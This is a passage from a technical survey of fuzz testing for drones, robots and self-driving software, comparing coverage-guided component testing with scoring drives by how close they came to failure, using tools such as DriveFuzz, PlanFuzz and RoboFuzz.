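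These 19 bugs are 16 per cent of the sample. Simple wiring mistakes, such as two nodes using different names for the same topic, caused 23 bugs, and many of those would show up on almost any run. The true share of timing bugs may be higher, because Chen and colleagues included only bugs that developers had fixed, and a crash that nobody can reproduce is hard to fix.

### Faults that cross from one layer to another

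An error in one layer of a driving system can cause a failure in a later layer. Because the system runs in a closed loop, even a control error can cause a failure in perception.

Kim and colleagues found an example, listed as bug 17, when they tested Autoware with DriveFuzz. Autoware's controller picks a look-ahead point on the planned path and steers towards it in a smooth curve, rather than through every point in between. The default settings made the minimum distance to the look-ahead point too large. When the car entered a sharp right turn at low speed, the curve cut across the corner and the car drove over the kerb. The perception software then failed to identify the objects on this unexpected route, and the car hit obstacles such as fences and street lights.

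A test of the controller alone could easily miss this, because the controller follows its curve exactly as configured. A test of perception on images taken from the lane could also miss it, because perception fails on a view that appears only after the controller's error has taken the car out of the lane.

In another Autoware bug, the car reached the bottom of a steep hill, where the road levelled out. With the car's nose still pointing down, the lidar registered the flat road ahead as an obstacle, and the planner stopped the car. The car never moved again, presumably because a stationary car keeps getting the same scan. The mistake began in sensing and perception, but DriveFuzz detected it as a car standing still for too long.

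This makes failures hard to diagnose. When an image parser crashes, the crash report usually gives the line of code where it stopped, and the mistake is often nearby. DriveFuzz reports only that the car hit something, broke a traffic rule or got stuck. To find the cause, Kim and colleagues replayed the recorded messages and checked each layer in turn, from the sensors' measurements to the controller's commands.

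### People and traffic that react

In the model above, the disturbances w_0, w_1 and so on are a list that the tester writes in advance. This works for wind, rain and fog, which don't respond to the vehicle, but it works less well for other road users. Some of the cars in DriveFuzz react to the car under test, so the disturbance at each step depends partly on the state, and one mutation can change the rest of the drive in ways that weren't specified in the mutation.

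A human operator is another controller in the same loop, with a memory and a view of the situation that may be wrong. *HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 accident with one of the team's own drones. The drone crossed a geofence, a virtual boundary, for which the pilot had set no response. The pilot had also left the throttle slightly above neutral and did not react in time when the drone flew off course. It climbed to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400 feet.

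The HIFuzz testing framework varies human actions as test inputs. Each action has preconditions, as in "switch to STABILIZED mode while the drone is flying in OFFBOARD mode". If the drone never reaches the required mode and stage of flight, the action never happens and the test doesn't count. One scenario combined flight modes, stages of flight, throttle positions, winds, geofence settings and three human actions, which gave about 160,524 possible configurations before any variation in the exact timing of each action.

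Chambers and colleagues ran 700 tests in simulation, with software in place of the pilot. They sorted the results into nine clusters and deliberately picked 29 abnormal and borderline cases for two team members to repeat with a real handheld controller and a simulated drone. They judged 19 of the 29 problematic, but this isn't a failure rate because of how the cases were picked.

In three of the tests, the pilot pressed the kill switch, which should stop the motors. In one, the drone landed at once, as intended. In another, it flew back to its launch point. In the third, the onboard autopilot did not detect that the pilot had intervened, and the two competed for control until the drone crashed. As with the reposition command, the effect of the kill switch depended on the drone's state at the time.

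Software that simulates a pilot follows a script, so it can't show how people will really behave. In the field, pilots almost always remembered to move the throttle during take-off, but often put it slightly out of position because they were busy supervising several drones. Chambers and colleagues changed the take-off procedure so that the throttle could start in neutral. They also mention a fault that affected about one in seven real take-offs for several months but never appeared in the simulator.

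### What works for servers and file systems

State also makes ordinary software harder to fuzz. A mail server, for example, accepts the text of a message only after the client has named a sender and a recipient. *SNPSFuzzer* (2022) says that network servers in general enter a particular state only after receiving a particular message. File systems and databases can depend on a much longer history. *Testing Storage-System Correctness* (Wang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) explains that logs, indexes and the layout of data on disk all preserve traces of earlier operations, so the same request can have different results depending on when it arrives. Some faults appear only after long use or repeated crashes and recoveries.

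Fuzzers for this kind of software can handle state in several ways, but all of them are less effective on a drone or a car.

The simplest way to handle states that depend on history is to make the input a sequence. *APFuzz* (2026), a fuzzer for network protocols, starts from real exchanges of messages with a server and mutates them. Scenario fuzzers already mutate the movements of other cars in much the same way. With a drone, the fuzzer also has to choose when to send each command, because the drone keeps moving between commands, whereas a server usually changes little while it waits for the next message.

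Fuzzers can also use the program's state as feedback. *A Survey of Network Protocol Fuzzing* (2024) describes methods in which a programmer annotates the code by hand, and others in which the fuzzer monitors variables that record the protocol's state. It cites an argument from work on the fuzzer IJON that two tests can have the same code coverage and still take the program through different states. *Stateful Greybox Fuzzing* (2022) automates the search for such variables. Programmers often store a protocol's state in a variable with a short list of named values, and the paper's fuzzer finds these variables by matching patterns in the source code. It records the order in which their values change and steers towards states it has rarely or never visited.

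A fuzzer could track part of a drone's state, such as its flight mode, which has a short list of named values. If it recorded each pair of mode and command, it would keep the first test that sent a reposition command in Hold mode. But it could not tell from the mode alone that the drone had moved. *StateAFL* (2021) found a similar problem with servers, whose response codes often reflect only the result of the last request and not the server's current state. StateAFL therefore doesn't rely on response codes.

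Position, speed and tilt vary continuously. If a fuzzer treated every new altitude as a new state, almost every run would count as a discovery and its queue would fill with near-duplicates. Physical-state coverage therefore has to define which differences matter. Some of the state is also outside the software. For example, the flight code holds only an estimate of the drone's true position.

A fuzzer can skip the history that leads to a state by making the state part of the input. Wang and colleagues describe two file-system fuzzers, JANUS and Hydra, that mutate the contents of a disk as well as the operations performed on it, so the disk can start in a condition that would otherwise take a long time to produce. A simulator can likewise start a drone in mid-air at 20 metres a second, but the position estimator, planner and controller would all need the internal state they would have built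 up by that point in a real flight. Otherwise the test would mainly show how the software handles a sudden jump in its readings. A file system should cope with a damaged disk, but an arbitrary starting state for a vehicle may be as unfair a test as the invalid scenarios that DriveFuzz rejects.

Snapshots avoid both problems, because the system actually reached the saved state. The fuzzer runs the system to an interesting point, saves its full state, and starts many tests from that copy. If a drone takes 60 seconds to reach that point and the rest of the test takes 5, instant snapshots would allow 13 times as many tests in the same time. These tests would all share one history, though, so they could still miss a fault that depends on how the drone got there.

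Saving the full state is also harder for a robot than for a single server, because the snapshot has to capture the memory of every node, the messages in transit between nodes, and the state of the simulator, all at the same instant. Wang and colleagues describe the same difficulty in distributed storage systems, where a reset becomes slower and less exact as more components have to return to a consistent state.

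An exact snapshot is impossible with real hardware. Kim and Kim (2022) point out in *RoboFuzz* that a satellite receiver reports slightly different positions even when the robot is standing still, and that motors are too imprecise to return a robot to the same spot within a few millimetres. A drone that returns to its starting point for another test also has less battery charge than it had the first time.

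## The case for keeping code coverage and testing smaller parts

Some researchers respond to these difficulties by testing individual software components instead of a whole vehicle. In their view, code coverage fails on a complete drone or car because the unit under test is too large. Almost any drive runs every node's main loop, so new branches soon become rare (measured code coverage in Autoware levels off early), and each run needs a slow simulator. A planner or message parser can run alone, from a state the tester can restore, and its branches still correspond to decisions a programmer wrote into the code.

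Lee, Viganò and colleagues (2023), in *Fuzzing for CPS Mutation Testing*, fuzz single functions of satellite software because they consider the fuzzing of large systems "an open research problem". Kim and Kim fuzz whole robots but accept part of this argument. They describe coverage feedback as less effective for distributed, data-driven robots, and their tool, RoboFuzz, supplements it with other signals. Schiller, in *Open Challenges in the Field of Fuzzing*, argues from a case study of consumer drones that fuzzing rests on hidden assumptions that limit its use on such hardware.

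Still, few robotics papers focus on testing small units. Chur and colleagues classified only three papers as about unit tests, compared with 43 about simulation.

### Fuzzing a planner from the inside

*Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) tests behavioural planning, the part of driving software that decides whether to cruise, stop or change lanes. Its fuzzer, PlanFuzz, looks for harmless objects that make a car stop or give up a manoeuvre unnecessarily. An attacker could put such objects beside a road to block traffic.

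PlanFuzz's oracle is a set of planning invariants. Each one specifies a driving situation, conditions on the surrounding objects, and the behaviour the planner should maintain while those conditions hold. For example, if a car is following its lane and every nearby object is stationary and outside the lane, the car should keep going. PlanFuzz places objects at random, then moves any that break the conditions to the nearest allowed position, so it doesn't waste runs on objects that actually block the road.

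A flaw in version 5.0 of Apollo shows how the fuzzer finds its way. To decide whether a lane is passable, the planner takes the width of the lane and subtracts any part that lies within 0.4 metres of a stationary object. If what remains is narrower than the car, 2.11 metres by default, the planner marks the lane as blocked. In a lane 2.7 metres wide, two cardboard boxes just outside the lines leave

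2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres.

The lane is empty, but on a single-lane road the car stops and never moves again.

Now suppose one box already touches the left line from outside, and the fuzzer is moving the other, which stands x metres outside the right line. For x below 0.4, the remaining width is 1.9 + x metres, so the car stops only if x is less than 0.21. Moving the box from x = 0.35 to x = 0.25 reduces the difference between the remaining width and the car's width from 14 centimetres to 4, but branch coverage doesn't show this progress because the planner still takes the same branch.

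PlanFuzz measures that gap. Before testing, it analyses the planner's code to find the comparisons that a stop decision depends on, and adds instructions to record the values on both sides of each. After each run, it adds up how far those comparisons were from the outcomes that lead to a stop, and it creates new tests from the cases with the smallest totals. FOX does something similar for unexplored branches in ordinary programs. PlanFuzz isn't strictly coverage-guided, because it favours tests that come closer to a chosen branch over tests that reach new code, but it belongs to this school because it uses measurements from inside the program to guide testing.

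Testing the planner alone also makes it much easier to restart from the same state. Wan and colleagues recorded 40 simulated drives and used the input to each planning decision as a separate seed. PlanFuzz restores a saved copy of the planner's internal variables before each test, so it doesn't need a simulator or the memory of the other nodes.

It found nine flaws in three planners, two from different versions of Apollo and one from Autoware. Eight came from rules or settings that were too cautious, and one was probably a coding mistake. In one case, two bicycles parked off the road near a four-way stop kept Apollo waiting indefinitely for them to go first. None of the nine would have crashed the program.

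Wan and colleagues then removed parts of the design to see which ones mattered, running each version ten times for up to 24 hours.

| Version | Flaws found again | Average time to find one |
|---|---|---|
| Full PlanFuzz | 9 of 9 | 46 seconds |
| Random sampling in place of the distance measure | 9 of 9 | 208 seconds |
| Distance measure, but no enforcement of the conditions on objects | 9 of 9 | 165 seconds |
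| General-purpose mutator with neither | 0 of 9 | none in 24 hours |

On average, full PlanFuzz found a flaw in less than a third of the time DriveFuzz takes to simulate one drive. The comparison somewhat favours PlanFuzz, because all four versions started from seeds on which it had already succeeded. Random sampling also found all nine flaws, taking about 21 minutes on average for Apollo's blocked-lane flaw and less than four minutes for each of the others. For the other eight, dropping the conditions on objects slowed the search more than dropping the guidance did.

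A flaw found by testing a planner alone might never appear in a complete car. PlanFuzz gives the planner the exact positions of all objects, whereas a real perception system might miss a box or misjudge its distance. Wan and colleagues therefore replayed three of the flaws in a simulator with the full driving software, more than ten times each. In the Autoware replay, the car stopped about ten metres before two boxes at the roadside and was still there half an hour later. They also drove a real car by hand between a cardboard box and a bin, then ran Autoware's detection and planning nodes on the recorded sensor data. The planning output was to stop in every frame. The evidence for the other six flaws comes from the planner alone.

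### Robot plans and satellite components

Many robots have a high-level plan, a program that calls ready-made modules for seeing, moving and gripping. In *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Plan-based Robotics*, Meywerk, Herdt and Drechsler tested a plan that sorts milk, cereal and bowls onto three shelf boards. The fuzzer generates a string of bytes, and each pair of bytes places one object in the room. The robot carries out the plan in a fast simulator with simplified physics, followed by a check for misplaced objects.

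Thirty runs of five hours each all found the same seven errors. In one of these errors, the robot left an object in place because a shelf board hid it from the camera. An error like this depends on the scene as well as the code, so testing one program can expose some faults in how the robot deals with its surroundings.

The experiment gives much weaker support for branch coverage as a guide. The plan has only 52 branching instructions, and the fuzzer reached every reachable branch after 98 seconds on average, so for most of each five-hour run it had no new branches to guide it. It found all seven errors in each of 30 runs, and 94 of these 210 first discoveries came after branch coverage had peaked. The hardest error took 39 minutes to find on average.

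Meywerk and colleagues also tried their own measure, action coverage. It sorts the robot's possible actions into 87 groups, by details such as which arm it uses, what it picks up and where it puts it, and counts how many groups have occurred. Action coverage took 113 minutes on average to peak, and only two of the 210 discoveries came later, so it is a far better sign of when to stop testing. But the fuzzer found the errors no faster with action coverage as feedback than with branch coverage. The experiment didn't include an unguided fuzzer, so it can't show whether either kind of guidance helped.

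Restarting may help a stalled search. Schiller found that resetting a coverage-guided fuzzer from time to time improved its exploration and helped it find more bugs, but he did not report trying this on a robot plan.

Lee and colleagues used fuzzing to measure how well tests exercise even smaller functions, those in satellite software. In mutation testing, engineers plant small faults in copies of a program and see which ones the tests detect. (Here, "mutation" means a change to the program, not to its input as in fuzzing.) For each planted fault, their tool, MOTIF, generates a driver that passes the same fuzzed input to the original function and the faulty copy, and reports any difference between the outputs. The original serves as the oracle, so engineers don't have to specify the correct output.

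MOTIF was tested on software components of satellites now in orbit and compared with symbolic execution, which treats inputs as unknowns and solves for values that reach a given line. Of the planted faults that existing tests had missed, MOTIF caught a share 47 percentage points higher than symbolic execution did in a library for encoding data, and 11 points higher in part of a utility library. Symbolic execution did not work on a mathematical library or the rest of the utility library, where MOTIF caught 36 and 41 per cent of these faults respectively. These figures show that fuzzing exercises such functions fairly thoroughly, but not how many real bugs it would find, since an error in the original function would also appear in the copy with the planted fault and cause no difference between them.

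### Following program paths through time

Even a small controller is hard to test fully once it runs in a closed loop. *Rampo* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2024) gives the example of a program with three possible paths. Ordinary branch coverage is complete once each path has run. But if the program runs ten times in a row and can take any path each time, there are 3^10 = 59,049 possible sequences, and a dangerous speed or position may build up only over one particular sequence.

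Their tool, Rampo, first analyses the compiled program to find the conditions for each path and the range of commands that the path can issue. In one example, a controller for a drone that moves only up and down issues the command u = 4x − 6 when the drone's position x is between −1 and −0.5. That path can therefore only produce commands from −10 to −8.

Rampo next searches a model of the physics for a run that breaks a safety rule, using only commands within those ranges. Its search tool, called a falsifier, tries many runs and adjusts them to get closer to a violation. When Rampo finds a violation, it works out which path the program would have taken at each step, narrows the ranges around that sequence, and checks whether the real program can produce it. When a search finds nothing, Rampo drops all the sequences that share those ranges.

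In the drone example, with a limit of 50 searches, Rampo took 191 seconds to find 14 distinct sequences of program paths that broke the rule. The falsifier, run 50 times on the program and the drone together as a single black box, took 147 seconds to find nine. Several of these sequences may come from the same mistake in the code.

Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025) draw on this approach in *RampoNN* to criticise existing fuzzers, including PGFuzz and DriveFuzz, for largely treating the controller and the physics as a black box. They argue that these tools may therefore keep testing behaviour that the software can't command or that the vehicle can't physically reach. A fuzzer that used the structure of the controller could rule out that behaviour without simulating it.

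RampoNN does this by calculating limits on what a whole group of sequences can do. It scores each run by its safety margin. For a water tank whose level h must not exceed 8, the margin is

ρ = the smallest value of 8 − h_t over all time steps t,

and the run is unsafe if ρ is negative. A neural network stands in for the physics, and a second one calculates the margin. Both have a mathematical form that lets RampoNN compute a lowest and highest possible ρ for every run in a group at once. If the lowest is above zero, all of those runs are safe and RampoNN discards the group. If the highest is below zero, all of them are unsafe. If the range includes zero, RampoNN splits the group further, and the falsifier searches whatever remains undecided at the end.

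One engine controller in the tests had four paths, so there were 4^10, or about a million, possible path sequences over ten steps. Of four methods given three hours each, only RampoNN found the violations that emerged late in a sequence. Tsujio and colleagues also used RampoNN to revise the controller. The first version, a single formula, let the engine exceed its limits. They added a rule for high speeds, and within about a minute RampoNN found a new violation in the switch between the two rules. It found no violations in the third version after 17 minutes.

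This is good evidence that knowing a controller's paths can save a lot of searching, but both tools have so far worked only on controllers of fewer than 30 lines. RampoNN assumes that each command depends only on the current state. If a controller has memory, the tester has to add every stored value to the state, which makes the analysis larger. The safety guarantee also depends on a known limit to the error of the network that replaces the physics, which would be hard to establish for a car in traffic.

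### Neural networks have few branches to cover

All of these methods rely on decisions that programmers wrote into the code as branches, and a neural network contains hardly any. In each layer, units called neurons multiply their inputs by stored numbers, add up the results, and apply a simple function. Largely the same instructions run on different numbers whether the camera shows a pedestrian or an empty road, so a single image can cover almost all the code.

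Wan and colleagues avoided the problem by testing planners written in ordinary code, which they described in 2022 as the general practice in industry. They suggest that if learned planners become common, a fuzzer could use the network's gradients instead of distances to branches. Gradients measure how the output changes with small changes to the input.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed a more direct substitute for branch coverage in *DeepXplore*. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input, and

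neuron coverage = covered neurons / all neurons.

DeepXplore showed that ten randomly chosen inputs could run all of a network's code while activating no more than about a third of its neurons. It then altered images to activate new neurons and to make several networks trained for the same task disagree. It found thousands of errors, including cases where a driving network would have steered into a guard rail. But the search for disagreement could have produced many of these errors without neuron coverage.

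Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that coverage-guided tools for neural networks find errors mainly because they search for inputs that fool the network, and that high coverage contributes little. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that pushing a test generator towards higher neuron coverage made it find fewer defects, produce less natural-looking images, and skew the network's answers towards a few categories.

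There is fairly strong evidence that neuron coverage is a poor guide for testing. One likely reason is that a neuron need not correspond to any particular case, whereas a programmer writes a branch to handle one. The tester also chooses the threshold above which a neuron counts as covered. This leaves the component approach without a good equivalent of branch coverage for learned perception or planning.

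### Faults between the parts

Critics of part-by-part testing point out that many faults arise only when parts work together, and bug records support this. Among 1,402 closed bug reports from ten ROS projects, Chen and colleagues confirmed 364 interaction bugs, or 26 per cent. The true share may be higher, because their keyword search could have missed some. Of the 121 bugs they studied closely, 83 involved interactions between software nodes, 18 between software and hardware, and 20 between the robot and its environment.

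A node may do very little on its own. In *ROZZ*, Xie, Bai and colleagues call testing a separate ROS node "often meaningless" because nodes work by exchanging messages. They ran Ros2-fuzz, an existing tool that sends mutated messages to one node, on five navigation programs for 24 hours each. It covered 12,000 branches and found no bugs.

Defenders of the approach can reply that the unit under test can include several nodes. Xie and colleagues' own fuzzer, ROZZ, runs all the nodes that take part in a task and labels each covered branch with the name of its node. If any node executes a new branch, ROZZ saves the test. It mutates user commands, configuration settings and recorded sensor messages together, and drops, repeats and reorders messages. On the same five programs, it covered 117,800 branches and found 23 bugs. Across ten programs it found 43, of which developers had confirmed and fixed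 20. In five of the 43, one thread freed memory that another was still using. Testing one function at a time would probably miss this kind of timing fault.

The experiment doesn't show that coverage feedback was responsible for ROZZ's results. Xie and colleagues also built a version that mutated only sensor messages, dropped some at random and used no feedback. It covered 112,300 branches, only 5 per cent fewer than ROZZ, but found nine bugs. ROZZ's wider range of inputs could explain much of the difference in bugs found. ROZZ also loses some of the speed that makes small units attractive to test, because its nodes control a virtual robot in a simulator.

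Testers can also find some interaction bugs without running a whole robot. Chen and colleagues describe a navigation program that crashed when several moving obstacles approached the robot. They class this as an environmental bug, but the cause was a function that could not handle a line whose two ends were the same point. A fuzzer running that function alone could probably have found the crash quickly. Another 17 of the 121 bugs involved messages with missing or badly formed data, or receivers that made wrong assumptions about the messages. A tester could look for many of these by checking one node's messages against their definitions.

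The reply is weakest for faults that depend on the closed loop. ROZZ detects memory errors and uncaught exceptions, so it would miss a robot driving into a wall if neither occurred. PlanFuzz checks only the planner's behaviour, and it holds the car's speed and the weather at their recorded values. Neither tool would report the Autoware steering fault, in which every program kept running while the car drove over the kerb.

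## The case for steering by how close a run came to failure

Kim and colleagues, who built DriveFuzz, would measure what the vehicle does instead of which code it runs. They argue that a dangerous bug in any layer of a driving system eventually affects the car's physical state, for example by causing a collision. They think a fuzzer should score each run by how close it came to a failure and mutate the scenarios that came closest.

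This approach works on closed-source products, because the fuzzer only has to control the scenario and observe the vehicle.

Its supporters also point to how soon code coverage stops being informative on a complete vehicle. While DriveFuzz ran Autoware for six hours, coverage levelled off at about 32 per cent, but the car went on to drive through new parts of the map, collide with things and break speed limits. Kim and Kim saw the same with the drone software PX4, where branch coverage reached 21 per cent in the first ten minutes and hardly grew in the next twelve hours. (These percentages make the coverage look worse than it was. Much of the code that Autoware never ran was for graphics or for modules not in use.)

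### Deciding what counts as a failure

A fuzzer can't measure how close a run came to failure until somebody has defined failure. The slides for Kim and colleagues' PGFuzz give the example rule that a drone must enter its fail-safe mode when the engine is hotter than 100°C (212°F). If a programmer mistakenly compares a Celsius reading with 212, the drone won't enter fail-safe mode at 150°C, even though the engine is overheating. The program won't crash either, so a fuzzer that looks only for crashes would miss the mistake. To catch it, the fuzzer needs the rule, the temperature and the drone's current mode.

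Testers call the difficulty of writing such rules the oracle problem. Chur and colleagues note that robots work in continuous and highly variable surroundings, which makes it hard to specify how they should behave. Even a clear rule can have exceptions. Crossing a yellow line is normally an offence, but it may be right if a stopped vehicle blocks the road.

Crashes still reveal many bugs in this kind of software. Of the 156 bugs that PGFuzz found in drone software, 90 crashed the program. The other 66 did not, so an ordinary crash oracle would have missed them. Of these, 20 made the drone fall to the ground, 25 made it unstable in the air, and 21 caused other unexpected behaviour, such as failing to enter a fail-safe mode.

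RoboFuzz is an attempt to define such failures for robots in general. Kim and Kim describe three kinds of bug that often leave the program running:

- The robot's data break a physical law. If a robot's position changes, for example, its speed can't be zero. RoboFuzz found that MoveIt 2, a library for controlling robot arms, reported joint speeds of zero while the arm was moving.
- The robot breaks its own specification, such as a documented speed limit.
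- The real robot and its simulated copy behave differently when they receive the same messages. The simulated version of TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, had a different top speed from the real one.

RoboFuzz tests a robot by mutating the messages that its nodes exchange. ROS rejects any message whose fields have the wrong type, so RoboFuzz picks one field and changes it to suit its type. It uses bit flips and arithmetic from AFL, and adds values that programmers often forget to handle, such as infinity or the largest number a field can hold. It can send a single message, such as a destination, or a timed stream of them, such as the stick movements of a remote control.

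One of these mutations commanded PX4 to accelerate sideways at 3,000 metres per second squared. The documented default limit is 5, but PX4 did not apply it in the mode that accepts commands from a second onboard computer. The drone accelerated as hard as its motors allowed. A new command for zero acceleration did not restore control, because the first command had already corrupted the controller's internal state.

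The TurtleBot3 is a less dramatic example. Its manual gives a top speed of 0.22 metres a second. When RoboFuzz commanded that speed, the firmware reduced it to 0.2108 and converted it to a motor setting of 266. The firmware accepts settings up to 337, but the motor's limit is 265, so the motor ignored the command and the robot stood still without reporting an error.

RoboFuzz found 30 new bugs, and developers had acknowledged 25 of them by publication. Not all of them support the case for watching physical behaviour. Thirteen were in ROS itself, mostly missing checks on data types. In one, a list meant for 8-bit integers accepted 65,535. Most of the eight PX4 bugs were mismatches between the manual and the code, and an oracle built from the manual can't determine which is wrong. Kim and Kim count errors in either as bugs, which is reasonable because other software may rely on the documented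 behaviour.

Writing the oracles took a person with college-level knowledge of robotics about two weeks per system. That is a modest amount of work for a company with one product, but a crash oracle requires none and works on every program.

### How DriveFuzz scores a drive

DriveFuzz uses three oracles, totalling only 119 lines of code. It reports a failure if the car hits anything, commits a traffic offence (speeding, leaving its lane or running a red light), or stands still for more than 60 seconds without a legitimate reason. To check the oracles, Kim and colleagues forced each of these five misbehaviours in 100 scenarios. The oracles missed four of the 500 cases, all lane departures, because of a known fault in the simulator's lane sensor.

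The search starts from a trip on an empty road in sunny weather. In each cycle, DriveFuzz adds one vehicle, pedestrian or slippery patch, then tries several mutations of the new item or of the weather. If none of them causes a failure, it keeps the scenario with the lowest score and adds something else to it. After a fixed number of cycles without a failure, DriveFuzz moves to another of its 40 starting trips.

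A tester can restrict what it adds to a scenario. One strategy adds only cars that cut in, a second adds only law-abiding traffic that gradually becomes congested, a third adds only road users who ignore the car under test or stand in its way, and a fourth adds only slippery patches.

The score is meant to capture bad driving that has not yet caused a failure. Kim and colleagues based it on American accident reports, which attribute 52 per cent of fatal accidents with known causes to reckless or clumsy driving, and on the habits that car insurers monitor. The formula is

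score = −(ha + hb + ht + os + us + c/md)

where ha, hb and ht are the numbers of simulation frames with hard acceleration, hard braking and hard turning. The terms os and us count frames with oversteer, in which the rear tyres lose grip and the car turns too far, and understeer, in which the front tyres lose grip and it turns too little. The last term contains md, the car's smallest distance from any other road user during the drive, and c, a weight that the tester chooses. A lower score means worse driving.

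DriveFuzz counts acceleration or braking as hard if it reaches 0.6 g (about 5.9 metres per second squared). It counts a turn as hard if the steering angle is large and the sideways speed is high. For oversteer and understeer, it estimates how much the car is slipping from steering angle, speed, rotation and sideways acceleration, and counts the frame if the estimate is at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

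Suppose a car turns right in the rain and notices a pedestrian late. It brakes at 6.5 metres per second squared for six frames, which is 0.66 times gravity and so counts as hard. It also turns hard for four frames, understeers for two, and passes the pedestrian at a distance of 2 metres. If c is 10, then

score = −(0 + 6 + 4 + 0 + 2 + 10/2) = −17.

If the other mutants in that cycle score −9 and −12, DriveFuzz builds the next cycle on this mutant, perhaps by adding a van behind the car.

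The choice of c can change which drive DriveFuzz selects. In another mutant, the car might drive smoothly but pass the pedestrian at only half a metre. With c at 10, this drive scores −20 and DriveFuzz ranks it above the first. With c at 1, it scores −2 and the first drive scores −12.5, so DriveFuzz drops the near miss in favour of the rough drive. The counts also depend on how many frames the simulator produces per second, because hard braking adds to the total in every frame it lasts.

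DriveFuzz found 33 new bugs, with 17 in Autoware, 13 in Behavior Agent (a driving program supplied with the simulator CARLA) and three in CARLA itself. Their variety is good evidence for watching how the whole vehicle behaves. Autoware lost track of its position when it drove under a bridge, apparently because it matched its latitude and longitude to the map but not its height. It also detected vehicles that cut in front of it but did not brake for them. Behavior Agent treated stop signs as red lights and waited forever for them to turn green. To save time, it also checked for obstacles only in its own lane, so it hit things while changing lanes or turning at junctions. One of the simulator bugs made CARLA apply less steering than Autoware had commanded, and the car crashed into a building.

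Whether some of the other bugs count as bugs depends on how much one expects of a car. Four of the 30 in the driving programs are failures to dodge vehicles or pedestrians approaching from behind or the side. Kim and colleagues class these as missing features. A developer could argue that the other party caused the collision, and the collision oracle doesn't take fault into account.

The list also doesn't show how much the score contributed. The three oracles would have detected the same failures if randomly chosen scenarios had produced them. In a small test on Autoware, however, DriveFuzz found more misbehaviours with the score than without it.

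### Stopping distance and unstable flight

Other fuzzers use a narrower score. In AV-Fuzzer, Li and colleagues try to minimise a score called safety potential, which is roughly the free distance around the car minus the distance it needs to stop. This is more informative than distance alone. A car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, but about 78 metres from 25 metres per second. A 30-metre gap is therefore more than enough at the lower speed but far too short at the higher one.

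AV-Fuzzer reduces the margin by which a run avoids failure, using a genetic algorithm that keeps the best candidates in a group, combines parts of them and adds random changes. Each candidate lists manoeuvres for the two other cars. When a run comes close to an accident, a local fuzzer searches more intensively around it.

A score based on distance to other vehicles can't guide a fuzzer toward failures that don't involve them, such as Behavior Agent's loss of control on a slippery patch. DriveFuzz could approach that failure step by step by keeping the patches that caused the most oversteer and hard acceleration.

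For drones, a useful warning sign is the gap between what the controller wants and what the vehicle does. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *RVFUZZER*, average this gap over a time window of length w:

deviation(t) = (1/w) ∫ |r(s) − x(s)| ds, from s = t to s = t + w,

where r is the intended state and x is the observed one. If a drone should hold an altitude of 20 metres but spends the whole window at 17, the deviation is 3 metres. A brief gust causes little deviation, because the drone soon recovers. RVFuzzer reports a failure if the deviation exceeds a threshold, and it also checks whether the controller's intended state has drifted away from the mission.

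RVFuzzer uses the result of each flight to find which values of a configuration parameter are dangerous. It assumes that once a value is high enough to make the drone unstable, raising it further will leave the drone at least as unstable, so it can use a binary search. Suppose a parameter has a safe default of 0 and a maximum of 1,024, and every value above 700 causes instability. RVFuzzer tries 512, which is safe, then 768, which is not, then 640, halving the range each time. It finds the boundary in about ten flights instead of a thousand.

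RVFuzzer found 89 bugs in ArduPilot and PX4 in eight days, and 87 of them were new. In 63 of the 89, the software accepted dangerous values outside the documented range. The other 26 are more worrying because the documented range included dangerous values, so an operator who followed the manual could lose control of the drone.

Kim and colleagues justify their assumption with control theory, and it seems sensible for many controller settings. But it would fail for the obstacle that Autoware hit only when it was between 14.6 and 15.26 metres away. A binary search from 0 to 50 metres would test 25, find no collision, and discard every smaller distance, including the dangerous ones.

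RoboFuzz treats disagreement between sensors as a possible sign of instability. The drone in its tests carried two motion sensors from different makers, which gave similar readings in calm flight but diverged during flips and collisions. RoboFuzz favoured messages that made these sensors disagree more, or that widened the gap between the satellite position and the software's estimate. Testers can add such signals without deciding in advance which accident to look for, but a large disagreement only suggests that something is wrong.

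### Measuring the distance to a broken rule

The scores described so far suit particular kinds of danger. Temporal logic, a formal notation for rules about time with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", offers a more general method. A run either obeys a rule or breaks it, but researchers can also calculate the rule's robustness, a number that measures how comfortably the run obeyed the rule or how badly it broke it. RampoNN's safety margin for the water tank is a simple example.

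The calculation starts with simple statements, such as "the speed is below 100". *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) defines the robustness of such a statement as the signed distance from the current state to the edge of the region where the statement holds, positive inside the region and negative outside. For two statements joined by "and", the robustness is the smaller of the two values, and for "or" it is the larger. For "always", it is the smallest value over the given period, and for "eventually", it is the largest.

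An example rule requires a car to always keep its engine below 4,000 revolutions a minute and its speed below 100. The table shows three moments from an invented run, with each margin given as a fraction of the limit.

| Moment | Engine speed | Margin | Vehicle speed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,200 | 0.20 | 70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 3,900 | 0.025 | 85 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 3,600 | 0.10 | 96 | 0.04 |

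The run's robustness is its smallest margin, 0.025. If a mutation raised the engine speed at the second moment to 4,100, the robustness would fall to −0.025 and the run would break the rule.

A falsifier, the kind of search tool that Rampo uses, tries to get this number below zero. The smallest margin also shows which moment and which statement to target. *Local Descent For Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems (Extended Technical Report)* (2018) describes S-TaLiRo, a tool that reports this critical moment and critical statement along with the robustness. In the example, the critical moment is the second one, and the critical statement is the limit on engine speed.

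If the margins were not divided by their limits, the result would depend on the units. The smallest margin would be 4, from the vehicle speed at the third moment, because the engine speed came no closer than 100 revolutions to its limit. The search would then favor inputs that raise the vehicle speed instead of the engine speed.

Taking the smallest value also ignores most of the run. A car that touches its limit for an instant gets the same robustness as one that stays there for a minute. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) proposes a measure that averages over time and over the parts of the rule. In a test with limits on engine and vehicle speed, minimising this measure led to more severe violations than minimising the usual one. Each evaluation took 0.41 milliseconds instead of 0.34, which is negligible compared with the time a simulation takes.

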